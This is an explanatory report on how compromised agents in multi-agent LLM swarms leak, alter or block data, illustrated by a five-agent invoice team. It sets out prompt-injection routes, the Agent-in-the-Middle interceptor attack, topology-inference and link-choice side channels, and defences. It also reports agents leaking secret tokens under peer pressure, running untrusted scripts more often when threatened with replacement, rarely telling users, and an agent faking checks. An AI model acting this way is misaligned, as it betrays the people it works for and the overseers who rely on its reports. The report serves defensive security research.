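# Compromised agents in multi-agent swarms: eavesdropping, data manipulation, prompt drift and denial of service

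## How agents in a group share information and how one becomes compromised

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more autonomous agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and interact directly or by changing a shared environment. Companies tend to adopt such systems gradually. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a personnel agent that processes a new employee and then needs an IT agent to open accounts and a finance agent to set up pay. In the broad sense, "swarm" means any group of AI agents that exchange messages or share files while working, though Reid and colleagues use the word only for groups with no central controller.

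Agents in a swarm rely on text that other agents wrote. A compromised agent no longer serves the group's task. It can read what the others pass to it, change what they rely on, or delay work that depends on it. The damage it does depends largely on what each agent reads and who can write that text.

### What an agent reads

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models that use tools autonomously in a loop. Ordinary software runs the loop. It assembles a text and sends it to the model, which produces a continuation that may include a request to use a tool, such as a web search or a database query. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. It repeats this until the model produces a final answer. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain,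 Hossain and Ansari, 2026) also requires an agent to update its state or memory after acting, which a simple chatbot does not do.

The model's context is all the text it reads before producing its next output. The context normally begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, followed by tool descriptions, earlier messages, tool results and documents.

A model keeps no memory between calls. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface through which developers call Claude is stateless by default, so their software resends the full conversation with every request. Developers can also write the model's earlier replies themselves. An agent's past is therefore text that a program stores, and the model has no separate memory to check it against. Anthropic is testing an exception in which its own servers store the conversation and delete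 it within an hour of its last use, but the model still depends on the stored text.

Long tasks outgrow an agent's context window. Developers commonly handle this by having the agent write notes to a file and read them back later, or by having the software replace the long context with a shorter summary (compaction). These notes and summaries influence the agent's later behaviour, so anyone who can edit them can influence that behaviour.

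### How members share data

Direct messages are the simplest channel. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature in which several copies of the company's coding agent work side by side, each with its own context. Each agent has a mailbox file on the user's computer, and the software automatically delivers new entries to the agent. A new teammate gets a task description from the lead agent, the project's standing files, and any later messages, but not the lead's conversation.

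In a group with a coordinator, that agent splits up the job, hands out the parts and combines the results. Anthropic's engineers report that a subordinate agent may use tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) on its part and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The coordinator usually works from that summary. Reid and colleagues point out that subordinates generally cannot see the full task, so it is hard for them to notice when an instruction from the coordinator makes no sense.

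The third channel is a shared store, which is any file, memory or database that several agents can read or write. In the hosted service that Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* covers, agents keep separate conversation histories but share one filesystem and one set of stored credentials. Operators can limit access by giving an agent only the outside tool servers it needs. They can also use memory stores with different permissions, which Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes. For example, agents can have read-only access to a company-wide store and both read and write access to per-user stores.

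The pattern of who can send messages to whom is the group's topology, which engineers draw as a graph with agents as points and channels as lines. Four basic patterns recur:

- In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next, so a member in the middle can alter everything that goes past it.
- In a star, all messages go through a hub.
- In a tree, the hub has deputies with subordinates of their own, and a deputy controls what its branch hears.
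- In a complete graph, every agent can message every other.

A chain, star or tree of *n* agents has *n* − 1 links, while a complete graph has *n*(*n* − 1)/2. With five agents, that means four links in a chain, star or tree and ten in a complete graph. Anthropic's hosted service allows one level of delegation, which makes a star. Its coding teams form a complete graph because any member can message any other by name. A shared store adds connections that a diagram of the messages leaves out, since an agent can influence another it never messages by writing a file that the other reads.

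### A purchasing team of five agents

Reid and colleagues list invoice processing among the uses of agents. Suppose a company runs five agents, connected in a star, to process invoices. They share a case file for each purchase, a ledger, and a set of notes on suppliers.

| Agent | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Staff requests, reports from the other four, the case file | Task messages to the other four, the status of the case |
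| Invoice reader | Its task message, invoices from suppliers | Amount, due date and bank account number in the case file |
| Supplier checker | Its task message, the case file, supplier websites, the supplier notes | A verdict in the case file, new supplier notes |
| Ledger keeper | Its task message, the case file, the ledger | Ledger entries |
| Payer | Its task message, the case file, the ledger | Payment orders to the bank, a confirmation in the case file |

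All of them also report back to the coordinator. The case file lasts for one run (one execution of the group from start to finish), while the ledger and the supplier notes carry over to the next.

Only the invoice reader and the supplier checker read text from outside the company, and only the payer can move money. But the payer takes the account number from the case file without opening the invoice, so a thief can redirect a payment by compromising whichever agent writes that number. The software may also not enforce all the limits in the right-hand column. If all five agents have write access to the same folder, only their system prompts keep the supplier checker from overwriting an account number.

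### Text that is both data and instruction

Programs in ordinary distributed software also rely on one another's messages, and engineers have decades of practice in securing such software. Programmers fix the format of each message in advance. For example, a payment message has one field for the amount and another for the account, and the receiving code treats whatever is in the account field as an account number, even if it is a sentence. Agents mostly exchange free text, which Schroeder de Witt treats as a main difference between the two kinds of system.

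Free text is a security problem because a language model can treat any text it reads as an instruction. The model predicts the next token from all the text so far, including the system prompt, an invoice or a colleague's message. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places text where the model will read it, and the model acts on it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely with parameterised queries, which make the database engine treat the input as data whatever it contains, but language models have no equivalent mechanism.

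Developers can mark outside text as data and train models to give the system prompt priority. David C accepts that these measures make attacks harder, but he thinks they impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that has none built in. He also thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. If he is right, designers should assume that the trick sometimes works and use ordinary code to limit what the agent can then do. He recommends that a model have only a party's privileges while it processes that party's text, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

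The privilege rule is easy to apply to one agent but much harder to apply to five. Giving the payer access to the bank can be unsafe even if it never reads a supplier's invoice directly, because the invoice reader's entries derive from that invoice and, if they contain free text, can carry the supplier's wording to the payer. To apply the rule, the company would have to track text through every summary and file. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that one agent's message should reach another as a bounded contribution and never as an unverified control signal. The company could get closer to this by letting the invoice reader pass on only an amount, a date and an account number, and by having ordinary code compare the number with a register of known suppliers. This would make the agents less flexible, because they need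 free text to deal with unplanned cases such as a credit note or a split delivery. Schroeder de Witt considers it still unknown how much performance such systems lose for a given gain in security.

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, argue that most security frameworks also rest on assumptions that do not hold for groups of agents. These assumptions are that a program follows a predictable path, that it keeps no state between executions, that trust boundaries are fixed, and that hostile input is recognisable. The last assumption fails in the purchasing team, where a polite note about a new bank account reads the same whether the supplier or a thief wrote it.

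### Routes to compromise

An attacker can change an agent's instructions directly by editing its system prompt or a file loaded with it. Agents in a group may share such a file. For example, each member of a Claude Code team loads the same project instructions when it starts, so a single edit can reach the whole team. Anthropic's hosted service gives some protection because a coordinating agent keeps using the saved version of each agent it lists until someone updates the coordinator's own definition.

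Perhaps more often, the attacker has no access to the system and relies on the agents to fetch the harmful text. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. David C describes a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. In the purchasing team, the same sentence could appear in an invoice or on a supplier's website. The text can also arrive through tools. Jing and colleagues note that even a tool's description, which the model reads before using the tool, can influence which tool it picks.

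If the supplier checker copies a false statement from the malicious page into the supplier notes, the statement stays in the agent's memory. The agent will read its own note next month and treat it as fact, even if nobody sends the page again.

A company may also get an agent from another party. For example, it might rent the supplier checker from a vendor and never see its system prompt or know which model runs it. Such an agent may have served someone else's purpose from the day it joined the group. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* groups compromised agents with compromised tools, prompts and plugins under supply-chain vulnerabilities.

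The last route involves no attacker. A supplier checker is no longer serving the group if it records checks it never made in order to finish sooner. An invoice reader that occasionally misreads a digit is unreliable rather than compromised, and Reid and colleagues focus mostly on failures of this kind. They report that an agent typically accepts another agent's flawed output without question, and the ledger keeper cannot tell a fabricated check from a mistake by looking at the entry alone.

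Many of these risks have already led to real incidents. OWASP, a security organisation that ranks common software risks, published a ranking for agents in December 2025. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) cite EchoLeak as a case of hidden prompts turning assistants into channels for stealing data, an attack on Google's Gemini as a case of poisoned memory, and a "meltdown" at the coding company Replit as a case of agents acting against their users with no attacker present. Their announcement also lists false messages between agents and failures that cascade through a group, but it gives no incident for either, so most of the evidence for those two has to come from experiments.

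### Members and interceptors

An interceptor is an outsider who reads or changes messages in transit without controlling any member of the group. Encryption keeps an interceptor from reading a message, and a digital signature lets the recipient detect a change. Neither protects against a compromised invoice reader, which holds valid keys and signs the false account number it sends. It may also give the coordinator one number and the ledger keeper another, which is an example of a Byzantine fault.

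The payer receives a wrong number whether someone intercepted and altered the message or the member that sent it was compromised. Comparing the sender's and recipient's logs shows which happened, because their records of the message differ after an interception but match when the sender itself was compromised.

Labels on messages only partly protect a group of agents. Claude Code labels messages from other Claude sessions to show the receiving agent that they did not come from the user, and a teammate cannot give consent on the user's behalf. This stops one agent from claiming the user's authority, but it doesn't verify the teammate's findings.

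### Four kinds of harm

Security engineers traditionally classify harm as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The purchasing team loses confidentiality if the supplier checker reads the ledger, which it has no need to see, and sends the company's prices to a competitor. It loses integrity if somebody changes an account number or a verdict. It loses availability if the ledger keeper never reports that it has finished and the payer is left waiting, or if the agents keep questioning one another until they have spent the month's budget.

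Agent groups need a fourth heading, persistence, for harm that outlasts the run in which it began. It can accompany any of the other three and works through carried state, which is whatever one run leaves behind that a later run reads. Some products now rework carried state automatically. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a scheduled process called "dreaming", which goes through past sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns and rewrites the memories, with or without a person reviewing the changes first. Such a process could turn a false supplier note into a general rule about suppliers, with no record of which website it came from. Restarting the purchasing team after an incident would clear the five contexts but not the ledger or the supplier notes, which someone would have to check entry by entry.

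## How a compromised agent reads data meant for others

A compromised agent can often get private data without breaking into anything. Other agents may send it the data as part of the work, or leave the data in a store it can open. It can also ask for data it lacks, and infer some things from whom the other agents talk to and what they do. Researchers have measured all four routes, though on very different systems and with different definitions of a leak.

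### Data forwarded in normal work

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, measured how far private data spreads when nobody is attacking. They used 485 tasks from business, finance, healthcare and law. Each task has a private value, such as a diagnosis or an account number, and a policy that lists who may see it. They ran every task with its original two agents, then again with extra agents not authorised by the policy, connected as a star, a complete graph or a two-level tree. They recorded seven channels: messages between agents, tool inputs, tool outputs, shared memory, logs, files the group produced, and the final answer.

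The share of tasks with at least one unauthorised disclosure stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but the recipients changed. A two-agent group has no added members, so disclosure to added members is 0% by definition. With seven agents and no attacker, the private value reached at least one added agent in 35.3% of tasks in the star, 44.1% in the complete graph and 49.9% in the tree. When an adversary inside the group also targeted the internal channels, the figure for the tree rose only to 52.2%. Ordinary cooperation accounts for nearly all of this exposure, so a compromised agent could collect much of the data by doing its job and reading the messages it receives.

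The paper also reports that the value reached a recipient outside the authorised set in 84.3% to 86.0% of tasks. This figure is hard to interpret because it is higher than the share of tasks with any unauthorised disclosure.

The main figures come from Qwen3-32B, but disclosure varies widely between models. Across the larger groups, disclosure to added agents was 57.1% to 65.8% with GPT-5-mini, 21.4% to 23.5% with Llama-3.3-70B and 9.3% to 11.5% with Gemini-3.7-Flash. Even Gemini, with the lowest average, often disclosed some kinds of data. In the tree, it forwarded structured identifiers such as account numbers in at most 3.7% of cases, but internal notes in 36.4% and criminal histories in 63.6%. A purchasing team running on such a model might keep a supplier's account number private but still share a remark that the supplier is close to bankruptcy.

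### Shared stores and internal channels

An agent can read data in a shared store without another agent forwarding it. Once the invoice reader has entered a supplier's account number in the purchasing team's case file, a compromised supplier checker can read it there.

Ogundoyin and Ikram compared exposure in two frameworks, which are software libraries that run agents and carry data between them. In the seven-agent tree, they measured how many steps separated the added agents from the agent that first held the private value. In AutoGen, where agents pass messages, exposure was 34.0% when at least one added agent was a single step away and 2.8% when all of them were two or more steps away. The value could travel further only if an intermediate agent repeated it, which usually didn't happen. In LangGraph, which keeps a shared state that later agents can read, the corresponding rates were 55.9%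 and 60.3%, so distance gave no protection. Ogundoyin and Ikram caution that the frameworks also differ in scheduling and other respects, which may explain part of the gap.

People who check only the group's final answer will miss most of this traffic. Ogundoyin and Ikram report that in AgentLeak, a 2026 benchmark by El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, shared memory and messages between agents leaked protected data at 2.1 times the rate of the final output, and that an auditor who read only the output would have missed 41.7% of the violations. AgentLeak used one fixed arrangement of two agents, so the ratio may well differ in larger groups. Ogundoyin and Ikram found the same general pattern in their own test of eight frameworks, where tool inputs and outputs leaked most often and final answers much less.

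### Asking other agents

An agent that does not receive the data can try to get it by conversing with other agents. *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests this with MAMA (Multi-Agent Memory Attack). A group of four to six agents works on a harmless question, such as what the unique identifier on an adoption certificate is for. One agent, the target, also holds a private document with invented personal details. Another agent is instructed to seek information and to present it as necessary for the task. In pilot runs, a version that openly tried to steal the information often triggered refusals. In each of up to ten rounds, every agent reads its direct neighbours' latest responses and writes a new one.

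At the end, the researchers look at the attacking agent's last message. They count a private item as leaked if it appears there word for word, or if a second model can reliably infer it from that message. If *Sᵢ* is the set of private items in task *i* and *Ŝᵢ* is the set of leaked ones, then

leak rate = Σᵢ |*Ŝᵢ*| / Σᵢ |*Sᵢ*|

The formula pools the items across tasks. If the attacker recovers all four items in one task and none of the six in another, the leak rate is 4/10, or 40%. Averaging the two tasks' leak rates would give 50%.

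These are the leak rates for groups of six, in percent, averaged over different positions of the attacker and the target:

| Topology | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 25.3 | 18.7 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Star with an outer ring | 23.6 | 15.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Star | 23.2 | 16.4 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Circle | 17.0 | 12.8 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Tree | 15.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
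| Chain | 13.0 | 11.5 | 2.2 | 4.1 |

For Llama and DeepSeek, denser graphs leak more. The two GPT models leak so little that the ranking of the graphs is mostly noise, and with GPT-4o-mini the tree even leaks the most.

Distance has a clearer effect. In a six-agent chain running Llama, with the target at one end, the leak rate was 21.8% when the attacker sat next to the target. It roughly halved with each extra step, falling to 13.5%, 6.4%, 3.5% and 1.3% as the attacker moved to the far end. In the star, the leak rate for an attacker on the rim was 30.8% when the target was in the hub but only 12.8% when the target was elsewhere on the rim. Most of the items that leaked did so in the first two or three rounds.

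Three of the four models date from 2024. The scoring probably understates what the attacker saw, because a compromised agent that read a private item but did not repeat it would score zero. This matters most for models trained to avoid repeating personal data. Such training may be one reason names and regulated identifiers, such as social security numbers, hardly ever leaked while dates and places often did.

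The way an agent asks also affects whether another agent discloses private data. Ogundoyin and Ikram scripted conversations of up to 20 turns and sorted the turns by type. When one agent asked another to confirm, deny or restate a specific value, the reply disclosed the private value 25.9% of the time. The rate was 2.7% or lower for every other kind of turn, including handoffs, explanations and small talk. Colleagues normally confirm figures with each other, so nobody in the purchasing team would find it odd if the supplier checker asked whether an account number was right.

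The company AE Studio tested newer models under more pressure. It gave coding agents a broken pricing service to repair and a secret token, and explicitly told them to keep the token private. The agents could visit a forum where 24 other agents had the solution but asked for the token first, and also asked the visitor to run a setup script. TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* reports that across 181 trials the agents posted the token in 15% and ran the script in 24%. On an ordinary help forum, the figures were 2% and 0%. When the researchers told agents that another agent would replace them if they failed, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% without that threat.

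Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* reports a follow-up of 49 runs in which the researchers did not mention the forum. The agent opened the forum anyway in 80% of those runs and posted the token in three. Of the nine models tested, GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 leaked most of the secrets that got out. Content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so neither has a complete score.

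Only 8 of the 43 agents that gave up the token told their users without prompting, but all 43 admitted it when asked, so a company could learn a lot by questioning its agents after each run. Since 15% of 181 is only about 27, the count of 43 must include runs from outside the main trials, but neither outlet explains which. The agents on the forum were also strangers. A request from a member of the same group might work better because group members have good reasons to share things, but these trials did not test that.

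### Inferring data from patterns

*Web Weaver* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker who controls one agent can work out most of the group's topology from the messages that agent receives, even if nobody discloses it. The topology is useful to an attacker because it shows which agent sits at the hub or passes data to the agent with access to money.

WebWeaver relies on differences in how agents with different roles write. The attacker first runs a similar group of agents whose links are known, records their conversations, and trains a classifier on them to identify the author of a message from the text alone. The attacker then runs the classifier on the messages that reach the compromised agent to identify that agent's direct neighbours.

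The attacker then has to guess the links between agents it never hears from. WebWeaver treats the topology as a grid of ones and zeros, with a one wherever two agents share a link, and trains a diffusion model on grids from known groups. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from data step by step. Left to itself, it would also overwrite the links that the attacker already knows, so at each step the software puts them back:

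*x*ₜ₋₁ = *M* ⊙ *x*ᵒᵇˢ + (1 − *M*) ⊙ *x*ᵖʳᵉᵈ

Here *M* is a grid with a one for every pair of agents whose relationship is known, *x*ᵒᵇˢ holds the known entries with the right amount of noise for that step, *x*ᵖʳᵉᵈ is the model's prediction, and ⊙ multiplies the grids entry by entry.

Xiong and colleagues score the result with F1, which combines the share of guessed links that are real with the share of real links found. A perfect score is 1. WebWeaver scored 0.79 to 0.82 without sending any suspicious messages, and 0.87 to 1.00 when it also tricked neighbouring agents into forwarding their message histories. These high scores depend on the attacker knowing who the members are and having conversations from a similar group to learn from. The researchers also used small open models from 2024 and gave each agent a distinct role prompt that probably made its writing easier to recognise.

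Encryption hides the content of a message but normally leaves visible its size, its timing, and which machines sent and received it. If the agents run on separate machines, a log of this traffic comes close to showing the topology, so an interceptor who cannot read the messages may not need a classifier to infer it. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, describe earlier studies that inferred private information from the packet sizes and timing of encrypted traffic between users and cloud-based agents, and from the sequence of websites that an agent visited. They consider the results coarse because a passive observer can only match traffic against correlations learned beforehand.

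In an attack designed by Liang and colleagues, the attacker adds a reference link to a page that the agent will visit. The link leads to a website, controlled by the attacker, that offers several topics. The agent picks the topic that suits its task, and the attacker sees which page it requests. A choice among *k* topics reveals up to log₂ *k* bits, so a choice among four reveals at most two bits, and each later page can narrow the subject further. With about six choices per question, the attacker recovered the concepts in the user's question with an average F1 of 0.89, although the agent never sent any private text.

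In a simpler test with four possible answers, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, the attacker identified the correct answer in 93.8% of usable trials from the agent's choice of link, 62.4% from the amount of data transferred and 58.6% from timing. The last two figures are only a rough guide, because the researchers deliberately built those signals into the page, and ordinary encrypted traffic would probably reveal less. They also tested single agents, not groups. In the purchasing team, the supplier checker would be the exposed member, because it visits suppliers' websites. A supplier could learn from the checker's choices whether the company was comparing prices or worrying about the supplier's solvency.

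Inference seems much weaker when the observer can't choose what information it receives. Ogundoyin and Ikram examined 179,098 cases in which no single source disclosed a private value and a judge model tried to recover it from context, from two channels combined or from two agents' views combined. The judge appeared to succeed in 550 cases, but the researchers checked them by hand and rejected them all.

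### Why encryption does not stop an authorised reader

Encryption protects messages from interception, but a compromised agent can still read any message sent to it. An agent's software has to decrypt a message before placing the text in the model's context, so a compromised recipient gets the same readable text as an honest one. Encrypted storage has the same limitation because it decrypts files for any agent with permission to read them.

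A company can do better by encrypting each field for its intended recipient. The invoice reader's software could encrypt the account number so that only the payer's software can decrypt it, and the coordinator could pass the number along without being able to read it. This works only if the agents in between don't need to reason about the value. The supplier checker does need to if its job is to compare the account number with the one on the supplier's website, but ordinary code could make that comparison instead and report only whether the numbers match.

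### Removing a link

The other way to keep data from an agent is to cut its connections. The table below lists every route each member of the purchasing team has to the supplier's account number, before and after the company removes the supplier checker's read access to the case file.

| Agent | Needs the number? | Routes before | Routes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice reader | Yes | The invoice | The invoice |
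| Coordinator | No | Case file, invoice reader's report | Case file, invoice reader's report |
| Supplier checker | Only for a comparison | Case file, coordinator's messages | Coordinator's messages |
| Ledger keeper | No | Case file, coordinator's messages | Case file, coordinator's messages |
| Payer | Yes | Case file, coordinator's messages | Case file, coordinator's messages |

All five agents can still reach the number after the change. The supplier checker can no longer read it directly, but the coordinator may repeat it in a task message or confirm it when asked. The company could close that route too by having the software allow only a supplier name and an invoice number in task messages to the supplier checker. Cutting the message link but leaving the case file open would not have protected the number.

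A list like this shows what could happen, and usually only some of it does. Ogundoyin and Ikram tried a rule that withholds data from an authorised agent if that agent has any path to an unauthorised one. They dropped the rule because it would have blocked 14 of the 17 legitimate disclosures in their sample.

Liu and colleagues recommend sparse or hierarchical topologies that keep sensitive data far from untrusted agents, but Ogundoyin and Ikram's results only partly support this. In AutoGen, the seven-agent tree exposed the private value to added agents in 24.7% of tasks, compared with up to 37.5% in the complete graphs. In LangGraph, the tree was the worst arrangement they tested, at 49.9%, although it has six links and the complete graph of the same size has 21. The likely reason is that LangGraph's shared state can carry data past the intermediaries, whereas agents in MAMA see only their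 neighbours' responses, so each intermediary has to repeat the data for it to travel further. A sparse topology would then protect data only in systems where it travels mainly through messages. Companies that use a shared store would benefit more from restricting who can read which fields.

The advice also has a drawback for hierarchies and stars, because removing links between ordinary members sends more data through the hub, where a compromised coordinator can read all of it. In the purchasing team, the coordinator has two ways of getting the account number, even though it doesn't need it.

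### Filtering by recipient

A company can inspect what goes over a link instead of cutting it. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter called RECONS that checks each message, memory entry and tool call before it reaches its destination. A detector looks for private values using patterns, a model that recognises names and similar entities, and a language model for information that has no fixed form. The filter then checks whether the policy allows the recipient to have each value, and disguises or removes it if not. It replaces an account number with a different number in the same format, which someone with the key can turn back into the original. It replaces names with pseudonyms, and makes sensitive phrases vaguer or deletes them.

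They tested the filter on 405 tasks that they had not used to develop it. These contained 34,884 occurrences of private values, and the results count occurrences and not tasks:

| Filter | Unauthorised values still readable | Authorised values kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Presidio, a standard tool that ignores the recipient | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction of everything detected | 28.3% | 20.5% |
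| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

RECONS stops about as much as blanket redaction and seems to do far less damage to legitimate work. But the right-hand column is based on only 303 occurrences, and the difference between RECONS and blanket redaction comes from 10 of the 405 tasks. The zero in the first row is also odd, because authorised recipients should have kept everything with no filter in place.

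Checking the recipient helps less than the table suggests. When Ogundoyin and Ikram replaced the recipient check with a plain list of permitted fields, 29.81% of unauthorised values stayed readable, barely more than with the check, and all the authorised values got through. Few of the tasks contain a value that one agent may see and another may not, so the recipient check rarely makes a difference. A purchasing team has several such values and might benefit more from the check.

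The detector had never flagged 95.5% of the 10,116 values that RECONS failed to stop, so better rules about who may see what would not help with these. It did worst on information whose sensitivity depends on meaning, where 55.7% of values stayed readable, compared with 23.3% of those with a recognisable format. It was also weaker on tool inputs than on messages. Both weaknesses matter because tool channels leaked most in the comparison of frameworks, and Gemini-3.7-Flash tended to forward the kinds of notes and assessments that the detector misses.

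Disguising values can also cause new errors. If the coordinator copied a scrambled account number into a payment request, the payer would have no obvious reason to doubt it, because it would still look like an account number. Ogundoyin and Ikram measured how well the altered texts preserved meaning but not whether the agents still finished their tasks. For blanket redaction in AgentLeak, they quote a loss of 30 to 65 points of task success in one passage and 4.7 points in another, so it remains unclear how much filtering hurts the agents' work.

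### Hiding the pattern

Filters can't prevent inference, because the message contains no private value to detect. *Illusion* (Cheung, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that tries to mislead the attacker instead. The system adds false links to the group and has agents send decoy messages over them. It chooses decoys that have little effect on the recipient's answers, and stops adding them if the group's output changes too much.

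Cheung and colleagues tested Illusion against an attacker that already has the text of the messages and wants to know who sent what to whom. Their strongest attack scored an F1 of over 0.87 without the defence and 0.62 with it. An attacker that tried to remove decoys first scored only about 0.5, because it also removed many real messages. Adding three false links used roughly 1,000 extra tokens. Accuracy held up in most of the tests, but the researchers could not rule out a loss of more than five percentage points when star-shaped groups answered hard science questions. They did not test Illusion against WebWeaver, which starts from one agent's messages.

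Illusion hides the topology but not the data, and may make the data less safe. Each decoy draws on the sender's real output and goes to an agent that would otherwise receive nothing from that sender. In the purchasing team, a decoy from the invoice reader to the supplier checker could include the account number. A company that used decoys would have to filter them like any other message.

For agents that browse the web, Liang and colleagues propose making page requests independent of what the agent wants to know. Their software downloads a fixed quota of pages without regard to the private task, and the agent then chooses among the local copies, out of the website's view. This reduced the attacker's F1 on users' questions from 0.89 to 0.39, whereas four existing defences had each changed it by less than 0.03. Those defences look for malicious instructions or outgoing private data, neither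 of which is present when an agent follows an ordinary link.

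## How messages are altered or forged between agents

An attacker who can intercept and change messages between agents can steer the group without controlling any of its members. An attacker who cannot intercept messages can sometimes do the same by posing as a member. Digital signatures stop much of this, but they prove only who signed a message and that nobody has changed it since.

### The Agent-in-the-Middle attack

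*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle, in which an interceptor controls the messages that reach one agent, the victim. The interceptor cannot change the victim's system prompt, tools or model, and it has no access to messages sent to other agents. It knows the group's task but not how the agents are connected or which models they use.

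The interceptor is a language model with a malicious goal in its own system prompt. Each time other agents write to the victim, it goes through the same steps:

1. It reads the messages before they reach the victim.
2. It judges from them how far its previous instruction moved the group towards the goal.
3. It writes a new instruction that suits the conversation and the victim's role, and sends it to the victim.
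4. If the victim follows the instruction, it passes the effect on in its next message to its usual recipients.

He and colleagues write the update as

*I*(*t*) = *A*(*I*(*t* − 1), *M*(*t*), *G*)

Here *t* numbers the victim's exchanges with the group, *I*(*t*) is the instruction the victim receives in exchange *t*, *M*(*t*) is the set of messages other agents sent it in that exchange, and *G* is the goal. *A* is the interceptor's model, which takes the previous instruction *I*(*t* − 1), *M*(*t*) and *G* as input and writes *I*(*t*). The model needs no training during the attack. If other agents reject what the victim said, their objections appear in *M*(*t*), and the next instruction can address them.

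The attack is hard to trace because the victim's own messages are genuine. Suppose an interceptor alters the coordinator's message to the supplier checker in the purchasing team so that the checker reports that a supplier has changed banks. The report does come from the real checker, and the sender's and receiver's logs of it match. Only their logs of the coordinator's earlier message would differ.

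### Results with GPT-4o

He and colleagues attacked groups of agents built with the AutoGen and Camel frameworks. The agents and the interceptor all ran GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The groups were a chain of three agents, a tree of two parents with two children each, three agents all linked to one another, and four agents with links redrawn at random for each task. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in biology and physics, and programming problems from two standard sets, HumanEval and MBPP.

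In the targeted attacks, the interceptor tried to make the group submit a multiple-choice answer with its letter moved four places along, so that B became F, or add a function to a program that recorded the names of the user's files. In the refusal attacks, it tried to stop the group from answering at all. These are some of the success rates in AutoGen, in percent:

| Topology | Biology answer changed | Code added (HumanEval) | Biology question refused |
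|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.1 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| Tree | 40.7 | 90.4 | 93.7 |
| Complete graph | 43.9 | 96.3 | 94.9 |
| Random | 51.5 | 82.6 | 89.2 |

Refusal attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time in 23 of the 32 combinations of framework, topology and task set, and at least 63.8% of the time in the rest. He and colleagues think this is because refusing is simpler than producing a particular output. An attacker who tampers with only one agent's incoming messages can stop the whole group once the other agents adopt the refusal.

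Adding code succeeded in 73.1% to 98.5% of cases across all settings, while changing an answer succeeded in 40.7% to 93.1%. He and colleagues suggest this is probably because an extra function does not interfere with the solution, so the other agents have little reason to object. A changed answer contradicts what they have already worked out. By the same logic, an interceptor in the purchasing team might find it easier to have the payer copy each payment order to an outside address than to change an amount that several agents have seen.

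The changed answers are also weak evidence that the agents came to believe something false, because the interceptor usually presented the new letter as a way of encoding the right answer for security. The new letters ranged from E to H and matched none of the four options, so a simple check on the output would have caught every changed answer.

The victim's position mattered at least as much as the topology. In AutoGen's complete graph, the interceptor's success rate at changing biology answers rose from 43.9% to 95.3% when the victim spoke third instead of second. In the tree, it rose from 40.7% to 67.4% when the victim was a parent instead of a child. The chain therefore looks worst partly because of where the researchers placed the interceptor. The interceptor's wording also mattered in the tree, where the least persuasive interceptor succeeded 19.5% of the time and the most persuasive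 40.7%.

Several assumptions favour the attacker. The interceptor can already read and replace messages, which in practice may be the hardest part. Nobody signs the messages, monitors them or compares logs. The interceptor knows the task, and its model is as capable as the victim's. He and colleagues report that a stronger model makes the interceptor more successful. The size of this effect is unclear, however, because they attribute the same 43.9% figure to GPT-4o in one place and GPT-3.5 Turbo in another.

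They also attacked two existing systems for writing software. In MetaGPT, which passes work along a chain, the attack succeeded at least 75.7% of the time whichever agent they targeted. In ChatDev, it always failed against the agents playing the chief executive and the product officer, but succeeded 45.4% to 69.3% of the time against the technology officer and the programmer. ChatDev fixes the goal and the output of each phase, and its early phases leave no room for code. Restricting what a message may contain can therefore be an effective defence, though it would suit a team that processes invoices better than an open-ended debate.

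### A repeat on newer models

Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*, rebuilt the attack from its published description, because the original code is not public. They ran it on Gemma 4 31B, a model from 2026, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding code to programs in AutoGen now succeeded every time, in all four topologies. In MetaGPT with Gemini, the attack succeeded on 90% of one set of programming problems and 100% of the other. On multiple-choice questions in AutoGen, the chain went from the most vulnerable topology to the least vulnerable, while the order in Camel stayed the same:

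| Topology | AutoGen, GPT-4o | AutoGen, Gemma 4 | Camel, GPT-4o | Camel, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.1 | 20.1 | 81.7 | 89.8 |
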